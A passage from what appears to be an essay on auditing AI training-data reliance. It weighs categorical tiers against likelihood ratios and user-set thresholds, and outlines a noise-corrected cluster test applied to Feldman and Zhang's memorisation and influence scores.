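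Giving the tiers names such as "moderate reliance" and "strong reliance" doesn't remove the boundaries between them. Biedermann and colleagues argue that such words mean little without a defined numerical scale. A scale that defines them divides the scores at the same points as the tiers.

Many forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio instead of a category. This ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (Ypma, 2024) describes a growing scientific consensus that this is the logically correct way to present forensic evidence. Biedermann and colleagues apply it to a man with a hair test value of 28, just below the cut-off of 30. In the data they use, 7 of 28 heavy drinkers had values between 20 and 40, compared with 2 of 14 low-risk drinkers. The likelihood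 ratio is therefore about 1.8 in favour of heavy drinking, although under the cut-off the same result provides no evidence.

The example also shows that this method needs a lot of data. Changing the range to 20 to 30 leaves no low-risk drinkers in it, and the ratio becomes infinite. Biedermann and colleagues see some robustness in the result because both ranges favour the heavy-drinking hypothesis. But an ordinary 95% interval for the first ratio runs from roughly 0.4 to 7, so these data barely favour either hypothesis. Grouping the values into ranges also brings back the problem of where to draw the boundaries.

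For an audit, the likelihood ratio depends on which alternative the auditor names. Under the t-distribution, the result from the five pairs is about 7 times as likely if true reliance is 1.0 as if it is 0.5, and about 150 times as likely as if it is zero. A developer and a critic could each quote the figure that suits them. Whether the system should fail the audit also depends on the prior and on how harmful each kind of wrong decision would be.

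The last remedy is to publish the estimate and let each user set a threshold. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) argue that categorical forensic conclusions rest partly on value judgements that go beyond the evidence, which is a reason for the expert to leave those judgements to someone else, who in a trial can be the court. In an audit, the user may be the developer, who can pick a lenient threshold after seeing the score, while the people whose records are in the training data have no say. Letting users set the threshold works best when they bear the consequences of their own mistakes, as a hospital does when it chooses between assistants.

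### When categories would be justified

Categories would be justified if scores fell into clusters with almost nothing between them and each source stayed in the same cluster across seeds and reasonable specifications. Any cut-off in the gap would then produce nearly the same groups.

An auditor could test for this in four steps:

1. Draw a few hundred sources at random from those the standard covers. A sample that is half planted text and half unrelated text would form two clusters whatever the model does.
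2. Estimate reliance on each source with several seeds, without a penalty or a cut-off for small scores. LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, which looks like a cluster.
3. Correct for noise and test whether the scores form more than one group.
4. Repeat the test with new seeds and with another reasonable specification, and count how many sources change groups.

The noise correction matters because noise can hide a real gap between clusters. Suppose two equally large clusters are centred on 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.6, the combined standard deviation is 0.63. Two equal bell curves show separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. That would be 1.26 here, but the centres are only 1 apart, so the scores form a single peak. Averaging nine runs reduces the standard error to 0.2 and the combined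 standard deviation to 0.28, and both peaks appear.

Two tests are common for step 3. The dip test measures how far the score distribution is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. The mixture-model test fits one bell curve and then two, adding the known noise to each, and checks whether two describe held-out sources clearly better than one. Neither test is sufficient alone, because a single lopsided group can also need two bell curves, and the number of peaks can depend on the unit of measurement.

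The problem with units is serious for memorisation scores. Networks usually get their own training images right, so an image's score is typically one minus the probability of getting it right without training on it. Suppose the log-odds of that probability follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3. Then 46% of the probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 11% are between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores have two peaks, near 0 and 1, although the images form one group. A nearly empty stretch is better evidence of separate groups than two peaks are, because it stays nearly empty in any unit that keeps the scores in the same order.

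Feldman and Zhang did not test for clusters, but they found similar sets of highly memorised images in repeated runs and across several network designs. Clusters would require this repeatability, but scores spread evenly along the scale could be just as repeatable. Feldman and Zhang also show example images with scores around 0.5, so the middle of the scale isn't empty.

Their influence scores offer a better candidate for a real category, because pairs scoring above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most pairs with lower scores looked very similar but came from different series. But an auditor could check for duplicates directly instead of inferring them from a score.

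Feldman and Zhang have published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so anyone can run the cluster test on them without training a model. The noise should be small. For each CIFAR-100 image, about 1,200 of the 4,000 models trained without it, so the estimated probability that such a model classifies the image correctly has a standard error of at most about 0.014.

Even well-separated clusters would not determine an audit limit. If the scores clustered around 0.2 and 2.0, a cut-off of 1.0 would separate the groups, but a standard based on harm might still set the limit for medical records at 0.1. Sources on both sides of that limit would belong to the same cluster.
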